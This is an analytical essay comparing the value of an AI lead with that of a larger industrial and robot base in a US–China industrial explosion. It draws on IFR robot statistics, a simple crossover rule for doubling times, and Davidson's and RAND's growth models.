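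Mining is only about 1 per cent of American output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Copper is the most worrying common metal. Binder estimates that if the economy grew tenfold, each tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much mining equipment as now, because the best ores would be gone. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the wires and motors would be bulkier.

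Chips may be a more serious problem. Another commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chip production would be too complex to double every year, however much companies spent. Binder doubts this because chips would be a small share of the equipment the economy needs. But he admits that he hasn't investigated it in detail and that his model could miss a chip shortage because it groups chips into a larger industry. Even if chips are a small share of spending, they can still cause a long delay if a new chip factory takes three and a half years to build.

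The age of the production data seems less important. The 2017 tables are the latest Binder could use, and newer or older methods would probably allow faster growth. A bigger weakness is that the tables describe an economy run by people, so they can't show whether AI will be able to run one. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, seems right that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder accepts that full automation may never happen, but says economists who predict slow growth for that reason are making a claim about technology rather than economics.

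It is also unclear who would want so many goods. One reader asked Binder who would buy a car every other day. Binder's article says that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only a little over three doublings. Many of the people who need the goods also couldn't pay for them unless someone shared the gains. After those doublings, growth would depend more on companies and governments building to stay ahead of each other. Consumers could still get richer meanwhile, since Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

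Governments could forbid much of the buildout. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain, because the factories could move to another American state or another country, and places that allowed them would quickly get richer. Milder rules would mostly add delays. In his model, raising the average delay for buildings from zero to two years lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 17. He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", given that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. In a race, though, a three-year delay that affected only one country could leave it three doublings behind.

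## What an installed base of robots and factories is worth at the start

China's factories have about five times as many industrial robots as American factories, and in 2025 they installed nine times as many. Most of these robots are fixed arms that repeat one task, and an arm that welds car doors doesn't help make more arms. In an industrial explosion, the companies that make robots, their parts and the machine tools used to make them probably matter more than the number of robots already installed, and so do the people who still do most factory work.

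### How many robots each country has

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, follows an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled manipulator, usually an arm, that moves along at least three axes and can be reprogrammed for different jobs. This excludes machines built for a single job, such as bottling machines, and computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal. The IFR separately counts the wheeled robots that carry goods around warehouses.

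The IFR collects data from nearly all industrial robot makers and estimates how many robots are still in use. The first column below applies the national shares for the end of 2024 from Müller (2025), *World Robotics 2025*. The installation figures come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, with more exact figures for South Korea and Germany from Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. The last column comes from IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

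| Country | Robots in use, end of 2024 | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.03 million | 354,000 | 193 |
| Japan | 450,000 | 36,200 | 452 |
| United States | 390,000 | 38,500 | 323 |
| South Korea | 390,000 | 30,200 | 1,066 |
| Germany | 280,000 | 24,800 | 469 |

China has by far the most robots but fewer per worker than any of the other four. Müller put its density at 567 robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2024, third in the world behind South Korea and Singapore. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* then cut the figure to 166, using updated employment data from China's statistics bureau. The estimated number of robots hadn't changed, but the implied number of factory workers rose from about 36 million to about 122 million.

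China is automating quickly, though. Its robot density rose by 147 per cent between 2020 and 2025, while North America's rose by 24 per cent. Jeff Burnstein, who heads an American automation trade association, told The Robot Report that China was likely to advance quickly at this pace. But to match South Korea's density, China would need about 13 million robots, and the whole world has only 5 million.

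If both countries kept installing robots at their 2025 rates, China's stock would gradually rise from five times the American stock towards nine times, so a later takeoff would probably start from a more unequal ratio.

### Who makes the robots and their parts

A decade ago, China imported nearly three quarters of the robots it bought, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By 2025, Chinese brands supplied 55 per cent of the robots bought there. China's exports of industrial robots exceeded its imports for the first time that year, according to UDN's *去年裝設35.4萬台 陸工業機器人冠全球*. China's share of world robot production rose from a quarter in 2023 to a third in 2024, overtaking Japan's, according to unpublished IFR data described in TechNode's *China installed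 nearly 300000 industrial robots in 2024* (2025).

Chinese brands do best where foreign ones have the least experience. They supply all the robots that China's textile and clothing industry buys and 80 per cent of those in food and drink, but only 59 per cent in electronics and 31 per cent in car manufacturing. Kokotajlo and others expect a country to convert its car plants first. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also warn that Chinese companies have reason to exaggerate their robot purchases, because the government subsidises them.

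Many robot parts, including batteries and motor magnets, come from China regardless of the robot's brand. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

In *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race* (2025), Martin Casado and Anne Neuberger of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz describe how China is catching up in reducers, the precision gears that Denain and Rivière consider the scarcest robot part. They say that two established manufacturers, Sumitomo and Harmonic Drive, have 95 per cent of the world market for one important type, and that a Chinese company, Green Harmonic, has more than 30 per cent of the Chinese market and charges 30 to 50 per cent less for comparable performance. These market shares are hard to reconcile, since China buys more than half of the world's industrial robots.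 The 95 per cent figure is probably out of date.

China depends more on imports for the most precise machines and parts. It makes more machine tools than any other country, but still buys many of its most accurate ones, and the electronics that control them, from Japan and Germany. Japanese, German and Swedish companies are also the leading makers of the best bearings. The Japanese companies Fanuc and Yaskawa are particularly strong in robot motors and their control systems.

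Companies also need expertise to combine robots into a working production line, and China has bought some of what it lacked. The Chinese appliance maker Midea now owns KUKA, a German company that specialises in robots for car plants and in building automated lines.

The United States is in a weaker position on its own. Casado and Neuberger say the country has no self-sufficient robotics supply chain and that robots labelled "Made in America" still contain core parts from China. Buying from allies doesn't completely solve this. Sony's image sensors, for example, depend on Chinese lenses and Chinese-refined rare earths.

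An embargo would hurt the United States sooner than China. If China stopped selling magnets, American robot makers would have to stop production when they ran out. If Japan and Germany stopped selling machine tools to China, it could keep using the ones it has, but it would eventually need more. By the time its stock of machine tools had doubled three times, seven eighths of them would be new, and China would have had to make the precise ones itself.

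### Could better AI get much more out of today's robots?

Today's robots mostly do a very narrow range of tasks quickly and accurately. Worldwide, 59 per cent of newly installed robots move objects or load and unload machines, and 16 per cent weld or solder.

Better AI could make these arms more flexible. An engineer now has to program most of them for each job, which is worthwhile only if the factory will repeat the job many times. If AI could write and test the program in minutes, the same arm could switch between small batches of different products. With a camera and suitable software, it could also pick up parts that weren't exactly where expected.

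Flexibility doesn't always increase output. The Chinese carmaker Chang'an has a factory in Chongqing where over 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles help assemble a car every 60 seconds. A cleverer welding arm wouldn't produce more cars if the next station still needed 60 seconds. According to Grant-Chapman and colleagues, the factory makes cars for 20 per cent less than traditional methods. That saving is valuable to a carmaker, but it doesn't produce the fast growth of machines that build more machines.

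Giving an arm a new job also requires new equipment, which may include a different gripper, cameras, force sensors and a new safety system. Somebody then has to move the arm and bolt it down again. A common rule of thumb is that the arm accounts for about a third of the cost of an installed robot system, so reusing an old one would save at most that third. AI could reduce the engineering costs, but it would reduce them for new arms as well as old ones.

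The existing stock of robots would also soon be small compared with new production. If factories were making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, which Denain and Rivière consider plausible, they would make as many robots as China has today every two and a half to five months. China's ability to make robots would therefore be worth much more than the robots it had already made.

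### Robots or workers?

In the first years, AI that helps human workers would probably add more to China's output than AI that improves its existing robots. China has 193 robots for every 10,000 factory workers. If each robot does as much work as five people, those robots do the work of another 965 workers. Doubling what every robot does would raise the total by about 9 per cent, while making every person a fifth more productive would raise it by about 18 per cent.

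In the United States, doubling the robots' work would add about 14 per cent, and the same improvement in workers would add about 17 per cent. In South Korea, the robots would add much more, 35 per cent, and the workers 13 per cent.

The country with the most workers doesn't necessarily gain the most. Judging by robot stocks and densities, China has about nine and a half times as many factory workers as the United States, but only about 1.6 times the manufacturing value added. The average American factory worker therefore produces nearly six times as much value as the average Chinese one. If AI direction raised every worker's output by the same percentage, the ratio between the two countries' output wouldn't change.

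China could gain more if its average factory is further behind its best ones, because AI would then have more bad practice to correct. That is plausible for a country with both Chang'an's plant and many small workshops. But some of the gap exists because Chinese workers have less machinery, and better instructions wouldn't close that part.

A large workforce might be more useful for building the new factories and for the jobs that robots learn last. Denain and Rivière think robot assembly plants would need relatively few people, and the United States could probably find them. It would have more trouble staffing all the mines, foundries and parts suppliers that support those plants. China already has experienced people in those industries.

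### Do more robots lead to better robots?

Casado and Neuberger argue that China's larger stock of robots will help it develop better ones. Companies trained language models on text that was already online, but no comparable collection of data exists on how to grip, push and carry things. Robots can collect such data while they work. Companies can use it to train better robots, sell more of them and collect still more data. Casado and Neuberger think this cycle could make China's advantage "virtually insurmountable".

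They have an interest in the conclusion. Their firm invests in technology companies, including World Labs, which the article praises, and they call for lighter regulation of robotics. They also claim that China has overtaken the United States, Japan and Germany in robot density, which no longer holds because the IFR has since revised its figures. But the amount of data depends on the total number of robots, not their density, so the revision doesn't undermine this part of the argument. Grant-Chapman and colleagues, who write for a think tank, also believe that Chinese companies have a decisive lead in gathering data from robots at work.

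But most of China's 2 million robots probably contribute little useful training data. An arm that makes the same weld a thousand times a day produces a thousand nearly identical records. Robots learn to do varied work from varied examples, so the few robots that already do many different jobs may be more useful than all the fixed arms. Companies sold only about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, most of them made by Chinese companies. In many demonstrations, however, a person was controlling the robot remotely.

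Operating robots by remote control can produce good training examples. A company that wants more can hire more operators without waiting for customers to buy more robots. China's lower wages would help with this, but that advantage is separate from having a large installed base.

Chinese companies also don't automatically learn from one another's robots. A state-backed centre is encouraging them to pool their data, which suggests that many would otherwise keep it to themselves. If they don't share it, the best American company needs to match only the best-informed Chinese company, rather than all of them combined.

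#### Learning without robots

Simulation could reduce the need for real robots. A computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once and let them fail without breaking anything. Researchers already teach four-legged robots to walk largely this way. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, although the real hand failed at most of the hardest scrambles.

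Simulation works best when the physics is easy to calculate. It is less reliable for soft, sticky or tangled objects, such as the cables threaded through a chassis in Casado and Neuberger's own example. But simulation runs on chips, and the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. When robots can learn a task in simulation, the United States can use that computing power to generate the training data.

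Robots could also learn from videos of people. These cover far more kinds of work than robots have done, but a video doesn't show how hard somebody is pressing, and a robot's gripper doesn't move like a human hand. Both countries can use online videos. If the most useful videos turn out to come from cameras worn in factories, China would have another advantage, because it has many more factory workers to film.

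Better AI might need less data of any kind. If the leader's AI could learn as much from one hour of robot work as its rival's could from five, that would cancel a fivefold advantage in data. The leader might also be able to use models trained on its rival's data. If Chinese companies release good robot-control models for anyone to download, as they do with language models, American robot makers can use them too.

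Real robots seem hardest to replace when looking for rare faults. If a fault happens once in a million tasks, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each do 1,000 tasks a day would encounter it about once a day, and a fleet of 200 would encounter it about once every five days. The smaller fleet would learn more slowly, but it wouldn't be far behind. A fivefold advantage would matter much more if the smaller fleet had only two or three robots, or if each fault appeared only in a particular kind of factory that the country with the smaller fleet didn't have.

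The data argument therefore supports the view that China would lead in making robots reliable in ordinary factories, especially if takeoff is slow and the robots get years of use. It gives much weaker support to the idea that the United States could never catch up.

### Turning a larger base into doublings

The value of a larger industrial base is the time the smaller base would need to grow to the larger one's starting size. If the larger base is twice the size, this takes one doubling. If it is five times the size, it takes about 2.3 doublings, because the smaller base needs two doublings to grow from 1 to 4 and then about a third of the time another doubling would take to reach 5.

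In general:

time = doubling time × log₂(starting ratio)

The table applies this to several measures of China's base relative to America's. The first two ratios use the manufacturing figures that Aris and Galvin report.

| What the ratio measures | China compared with the US | Doublings | Worth, if industry doubles every 5 years | Every year | Every 2½ months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added | 1.6 times | 0.7 | 3.6 years | 9 months | 2 months |
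| Gross manufacturing output | 2.9 times | 1.5 | 7.7 years | 19 months | 4 months |
| Industrial robots in use | 5.2 times | 2.4 | 12 years | 28 months | 6 months |
| Robots installed in a year | 9.2 times | 3.2 | 16 years | 38 months | 8 months |

The same factories provide a head start of years in a slow industrial explosion but only months in a fast one. The head start also grows more slowly than the ratio between the two industrial bases. Going from twice the leader's base to four times adds one doubling time, and so does going from four times to eight.

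None of these ratios measures exactly what a country needs to build robots. The manufacturing figures are too broad, and a count of robots leaves out most of the machinery in a factory. China is stronger in batteries, magnets and ordinary robot parts than in manufacturing as a whole, but it still imports some of the best machine tools. A reasonable guess is that its advantage lies between the second and third rows, at roughly one and a half to two and a half doublings.

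China might also need less of the shift towards machinery and metals that slows the first doubling in Binder's model. Its metal and machinery companies installed 78,700 robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That was 44 per cent more than the year before and about twice as many as the whole American economy installed.

Allies could remove most of China's advantage in robots. At the end of 2024, China had about 5.2 times as many robots as the United States, but only 1.3 times as many as the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany combined. Counting all four reduces China's advantage from 2.4 doublings to 0.4, or from 28 months to five if industry doubled every year. The four countries also make many of the precise machine tools, bearings and reducers that China finds hardest to replace. But China installed 2.7 times as many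 robots as the four combined in 2025, so their stock is falling further behind.

All these conversions assume that the two countries' factories are equally useful for further growth. If all of America's industrial base could switch to making robots and their parts but only half of China's could, China would lose one doubling relative to America, whatever the original ratio. If China started with five times as much industry, it would still be about 1.3 doublings ahead with half of its factories useless for this purpose, and would have no advantage with four fifths useless.

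## Where the balance tips between the two advantages

A head start and a larger industrial base are each worth a certain number of doublings, so comparing them takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose the leader starts automated growth L months before its rival, the rival's base is m times as large, and both industries double every D months once they start. When the rival starts, the leader's base is 2^(L/D) times its original size. The leader is ahead if this is more than m, which gives the crossover rule:

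L > D × log₂(m)

The rule and the worked examples that build on it are original arithmetic rather than published results. The rule assumes that the rival's industry does not grow until the rival starts, that both countries' factories are equally useful, and that both countries' industries then grow at the same constant rate. Under these assumptions, the ratio between the two industries stays fixed after the rival starts, so whichever country is ahead at that moment stays ahead.

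A leader six months ahead can overcome a rival twice its size only if industry doubles in under six months. Against a rival five times its size, industry has to double in under about 2.6 months.

### What the rule implies for the United States and China

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the industrial base. The table applies the rule to the earlier sections' measures of China's base relative to America's, and to an illustrative ratio of two. The row with allies adds Japan's, South Korea's and Germany's robots to America's.

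| What the ratio measures | Ratio | Lead needed if industry doubles every year | Longest doubling time a 6-month lead can overcome | A 12-month lead | A 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use, with allies | 1.3 | 5 months | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |
| Manufacturing value added | 1.6 | 9 months | 8 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| Illustration | 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
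| Gross manufacturing output | 2.9 | 19 months | 3.9 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Robots in use | About 5 | 28 months | 2.6 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| Robots installed in 2025 | 9.2 | 38 months | 1.9 months | 3.7 months | 7 months |

American models are about six months ahead. If the first robot factories double in about a year, as Forethought and Binder estimate, six months of growth would make American industry 41 per cent larger. That isn't enough to close the gap in industrial size on any measure that counts the United States alone. If industry doubled in six months, the lead would be enough on the value-added measure but not on the others.

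L is the time between the dates when each country starts automated growth, so it can differ from the model lead. If the leader is six months ahead in AI but takes three months longer to approve its first robot factories, L is only three months. If instead the rival has good enough AI but hesitates for a year before letting it run factories, L is 18 months. Sabotaging the rival would also add to L. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo predicted that the first group to reach superintelligence would look for ways to slow its rivals during its months without serious competition, and would probably find something fairly effective.

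Allies help most if they start at the same time as the leader. The five-month lead in the table assumes that the United States shares its AI with Japan, South Korea and Germany from the start. If these allies got the AI only when China did, their factories would still count towards the total but wouldn't have grown by then, and the United States would need a lead of about 15 months.

American allies might also remove China's advantage in manufacturing as a whole. If they together accounted for 11 per cent of world manufacturing value added, the two sides would be equal, and any head start would then put the United States and its allies ahead.

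### If one side grows faster

Binder calculates that a two-year head start gives the leader four times the production in an economy that doubles every year. That would be enough to offset a rival's industrial base up to four times as large, as long as the rival didn't grow faster afterwards.

Binder's other estimates suggest it easily could. Suppose the leader reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months, while a rival that starts at twice the leader's initial size reinvests everything and doubles every 12 months. After a two-year head start, the leader has grown 2.3-fold and is slightly ahead, but the rival overtakes it six months later.

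Energy policy could have a similar effect. Binder expects an economy that gave up fossil fuels to take closer to two years than one to double. If the leader gave them up and its rival burned coal, the leader's two-year head start would give it one doubling instead of two. A leader that began at half its rival's size would be level when the rival started, but two years later it would again be half the rival's size.

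A faster leader can also win from behind. If the leader doubles every D₁ months and the rival every D₂ months, and D₁ is shorter, the leader overtakes this many months after the rival starts:

(log₂(m) − L/D₁) ÷ (1/D₁ − 1/D₂)

Suppose the leader has a six-month head start and doubles in size every nine months, while the rival doubles every 12. The leader overtakes a rival twice its size after a year, and a rival five times its size after about five years. So modestly faster growth can eventually overcome a large disadvantage in starting size. But the leader has to keep growing faster throughout, even though the rival may have equally good AI within months and can copy the leader's factories.

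The early buildout probably favours the larger manufacturer more than the rule implies, because ordinary factories would have to build the first autonomous robots. Until robots do much of the building, their number would grow steadily rather than exponentially. Suppose the leader's ordinary factories can make 100,000 robots a month and the rival's can make 200,000. After a six-month head start the leader has 600,000 robots, but the rival catches up in another six months. If the rival can make 500,000 a month, it catches up in six weeks.

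The leader therefore benefits most if it can get through this early stage before its rival starts. Otherwise, it may spend its whole head start building what it needs for fast growth and grow little in that time.

### If takeoff is slow enough to rebuild

A longer doubling time makes a larger base worth more months, but the larger manufacturer would not necessarily benefit from the slowest possible takeoff. The rule takes the starting ratio as fixed, and in a very slow takeoff the smaller manufacturer would have time to change it.

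Suppose the rival has twice as much industry as the leader, and both expect automated growth to begin eventually and to double industry every year. The leader rebuilds its manufacturing with human workers, expanding it by 7 per cent a year while the rival's grows by 2 per cent. After a little over seven years, the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.4, and a six-month lead is enough to offset it. After about 15 years, the two countries have equal industry and the leader no longer needs a lead.

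Manufacturing growth of seven per cent a year would be ambitious for a rich country. Even at that rate, a six-month lead would take about 26 years to become enough, starting from a ratio of five. But *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* notes that Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. A country that led in AI but trailed in manufacturing could likewise catch up by copying its rival's factories.

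The larger manufacturer's best chance may therefore be a medium-speed takeoff. Chinese companies currently take months to match an American model, while building an industrial base takes years or decades. If automated growth takes several years, the larger manufacturer has time to get good AI, but the smaller one doesn't have time to rebuild its industry. If it takes several decades, each country has time to acquire what it lacks, and their starting positions matter much less than what they do in the meantime.

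A very slow takeoff wouldn't necessarily favour the smaller manufacturer either. On current trends the ratio of robots is moving in China's favour, and China might also learn to make advanced chips. A slow takeoff gives the smaller manufacturer an opportunity, but one it could easily waste.

### If growth keeps accelerating

If automated industry doubles faster as it gets larger, the smaller country needs a shorter lead than the rule implies, because it grows at the faster rate for part of its head start.

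The table gives the lead the leader would need if its first doubling took a year. The middle column assumes that the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of industry, which is within Forethought's range of one to five. The last column assumes that the growth rate doubles every time industry does, the fastest case in that range.

| Starting ratio | Constant growth rate | Growth rate doubles after every three doublings | Growth rate doubles with every doubling |
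|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.9 | 19 months | 17 months | 16 months |
| 5 | 28 months | 24 months | 19 months |
| 9.2 | 38 months | 30 months | 21 months |

Accelerating growth makes little difference against a rival two or three times as large, but it greatly reduces the value of a very large base. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* made a similar point about Davidson's example of a company that must double its physical capital nine times in nine months. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the company can start by doubling its capital every 2.4 months instead of every month.

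Acceleration also means that being ahead when the rival starts no longer settles the contest. Suppose the leader has an 18-month head start on a rival five times its size, and growth accelerates as in the middle column. When the rival starts, the leader has grown threefold and is still well behind. What happens next depends on why growth accelerates:

- If each country has to learn from its own experience of automated growth, the rival's first doubling takes a year, while the leader's next one takes about eight months. The leader overtakes about 15 months later.
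- If growth depends on how much industry a country has, the rival's first doubling takes only seven months. It grows faster than the leader from the beginning and pulls further ahead.

Davidson originally reasoned along the second line about an AI company that had failed to outgrow the rest of the world by the time everyone else had AGI. In its next doubling, the rest of the world would build more physical capital than the company had ever built, and so would learn more about building it. The rest of the world would then have better technology as well as more industry.

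He later noticed that this assumes only production experience limits technological progress. An AI company with much smarter AI might learn far more from each machine it built. It would also have built its machines over several doublings, using the lessons of each in the next, while the rest of the world would have built most of its machines at once. Both help the leader, but the advantage in learning per machine shrinks as the rival's AI catches up.

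### Davidson's growth model

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* explores the case in which size determines the growth rate. It uses a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output t years later, and k is the same constant for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate.

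Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another, and at first it grows at 10 per cent a year while the smaller grows at 5 per cent. The larger country has three times the smaller one's output after five years, six times after eight and 11 times after nine. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, it would still have only twice as much.

After ten years, the equation gives the larger country infinite output, which is impossible. Growth would have to slow as technology approached physical limits, and smaller countries could then catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader could prevent this by using its temporary advantage to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the leader controlled most of the solar system when growth slowed, it would keep most of the output.

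The equation also implies that a long enough head start can beat a rival of any size. If the leader's first doubling takes a year, its output becomes infinite after two years, so no industrial base is large enough to be worth more than a two-year head start. This is why the last column of the table above rises so slowly. Real factories would run into construction delays and shortages long before their output became infinite, which is a reason not to trust the equation for very large ratios.

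#### Why trade raises the threshold to half the world

In the simplest version of Davidson's model, the largest economy outgrows everyone else. The United States has about 25 per cent of world GDP, more than any other country, so it would win if every country got AI at the same time and none of them traded.

But countries that trade can specialise and share their inputs, so Davidson treats them as one economy. If the rest of the world traded freely, it would have 75 per cent of output and grow faster than the United States, whose share would keep shrinking. To outgrow everyone else without trading, a country would have to start with more than half of world output.

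A country above that threshold could still trade, but it could refuse any deal that let the others keep up, because it would outgrow them even if trade stopped. A country below the threshold would only fall behind if it refused to trade.

The United States might pass 50 per cent of world output by being first to automate its economy. Davidson points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar gain would give the United States about 70 per cent. America and its allies together already have more than half, so a coalition could meet the threshold much more easily, if it holds together.

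Davidson considers the possibility that countries might refuse to join a coalition that could outgrow the others, because they could be the next to be left behind. If 51 of 100 equal economies join up and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to their partners. He thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single country wouldn't face the problem, because its government could stop half its economy from breaking away.

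Cutting off trade would also reduce a country's output, because no country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines every country's output falling to a third, which wouldn't change their shares of the world total. If only the leader's output fell that far, the leader would need about 1.6 extra doublings to recover, or 19 months at one doubling a year. He thinks a country would be more likely to reduce its trade gradually.

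The model is more useful for understanding acceleration than for comparing the United States and China, because it measures size by GDP, which includes haircuts and legal advice as well as machine tools. The United States starts ahead of China by GDP but behind by manufacturing output. If growth depends on factories, the same equation would widen China's lead instead of America's.

#### Half of what, and by when?

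In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson accepted a different threshold. He agreed that a country could outgrow the world if, within six months of the software explosion ending, it had more than half of all physical capital, weighted by how useful that capital was for the new economy.

This threshold adds a deadline, because in the exchange the leader has to get above half of output before the others catch up in AI, which they can begin to do once the software explosion levels off. In the original model, a country with more than half of output can take as long as it likes to pull ahead, even if everyone has equally good AI.

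The crossover rule gives the speed this would require if we treat the rest of the world as a single rival that makes no progress for six months.

| Leader's share of useful physical capital at the start | Rest of the world compared with the leader | Longest doubling time that gets it to half in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 times | 4 weeks |
| 17 per cent | 4.9 times | 2.6 months |
| 20 per cent | 4 times | 3 months |
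| 25 per cent | 3 times | 3.8 months |
| 40 per cent | 1.5 times | 10 months |

Davidson doubted that physical capital would double in under three months so soon after a software explosion, though he found it hard to know. That pace would be enough only for a country that started with more than a fifth of the relevant resources. Beating China alone would be easier on most measures, but the rest of the world might then side with China against a country that was about to dominate them both.

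Davidson also revised his example of a single company. The version he thought most plausible had a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots whose number doubled in about a month at first, then faster. At a constant monthly doubling, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the growth rate instead doubled after every three doublings, the company would pass the rest of the world in under five months. The result depends almost entirely on acceleration continuing through more than ten doublings, with no long delays for construction or materials.

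### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Whether the leader stays ahead also depends on what happens after the rival starts. Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models the gaps between a leader and a follower instead of the size of each. He calls it a "decisive economic advantage" when the gaps keep widening by themselves until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model has three main gaps: AI quality (Δx), how widely each economy uses AI (Δz), and the hardware available to run it (Δh). Each is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means that they are equal. After any temporary head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

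- change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz
- change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)
- change in Δh = μΔy + λhΔh

The three λ terms describe how each gap would grow or shrink on its own. For the quality gap, a negative λx means the follower catches up by copying. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves every five years. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion.

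The other terms link the gaps. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), and better AI gets more use (ρ). A larger income gap, Δy, pays for more hardware (μ). The τ term applies only when Δz is larger than Δh, because the leader can't use more AI than its hardware can run. In that case, Δh also replaces Δz in the first equation.

#### The four cases

Sytsma considers four combinations, depending on whether hardware limits the use of AI and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

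| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds quickly | The gap widens if AI quality and use reinforce each other strongly enough | The gap widens if the leader turns income into hardware quickly enough |
| Investment responds slowly | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens more slowly | Quality, hardware and investment all affect one another, so there is no simple condition |

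With plentiful hardware and no intelligence explosion, the gap widens if:

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop between using AI and improving it, and the right side is how strongly the follower tends to catch up. If λx and λz are both −0.2, the right side is 0.04. The gap then widens if β and ρ are both 0.3, which makes the left side 0.09, and closes if both are 0.1, which makes it 0.01.

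When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the condition becomes:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can also keep the follower from catching up if the leader uses its higher income to buy more of it. Suppose λx and λh are both −0.2. If μ is 0.1, which Sytsma associates with spending about 10 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, the gap widens if β is above 0.2. If μ is 0.01, the gap widens only if β is above 3.8, far outside the range he considers plausible. So gaining a lasting lead this way seems to require investment on the scale of a major war.

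#### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each simulation covered 20 years.

In about 20 per cent of the runs, the two sides converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If they started level, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year to get that far ahead. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

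Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had an intelligence explosion. Another 80 (4 per cent) reached it by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two reached it mainly through the loop between using AI and improving it, because the leader usually ran short of hardware first.

In Sytsma's model, the length of the head start had little effect on whether the two sides converged. It mostly affected how large the gap became. With fast investment, 46 per cent of runs reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start, compared with 62 per cent after a 24-month one. The leader always starts ahead in this model, and the feedback determines whether it stays ahead. Under the crossover rule, by contrast, a few extra months can change who wins.

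He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but only 12 per cent of those with one. The 93 per cent figure comes from only 82 runs, but it makes sense that slowing construction would work better when the leader's advantage depends on it.

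#### How much it tells us about factories

The simulations make a lasting lead look more likely than the model does. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five eighths of the runs. Given his other ranges, the gap always widens when λx is positive, so all the convergence came from the other three eighths, or about 1,500 runs. Well over half of those converged, and only about 5 per cent reached a hundredfold gap. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion unlikely should expect convergence far more often than 20 per cent of the time.

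The upper limit of 0.5 also seems too high. Sytsma bases it on Eth and Davidson's work, assuming that AI makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for overall quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. On these assumptions, the leader's quality would pull away by about 65 per cent a year. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so at 0.5 the gap grows much faster than that. A leader whose AI is twice as good becomes four times as good in about 17 months, 16 times as good in under three years, and 256 times as good in a little over four.

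Sytsma draws the leader's initial advantages in AI quality, use and hardware from zero to one, so the leader never starts behind in any of them. This is a more serious problem for comparing software with factories, because his simulations leave out the contest in which one side has better AI and the other has more hardware.

His equations can represent that contest, in which the same feedback can favour the follower. In the example above with scarce hardware and heavy investment, if β is 0.5 and the follower starts with twice as much hardware, the leader's AI has to be about seven times as good for the gap to widen in the leader's favour. If its advantage in quality is smaller, the follower's extra hardware lets the follower learn more, earn more and buy still more hardware, until it overtakes the leader.

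Hardware in the model means chips, data centres and the energy to run them, so even this wouldn't be a comparison with factories. The United States has far more AI chips than China, so it is reasonable to assume the AI leader starts ahead in that kind of hardware. Factories and machine tools belong to the model's general stock of capital, and Sytsma gives neither side a larger starting share of it. He also treats the economy as producing a single good, so a country in the model can't be strong in robots and weak in chips.
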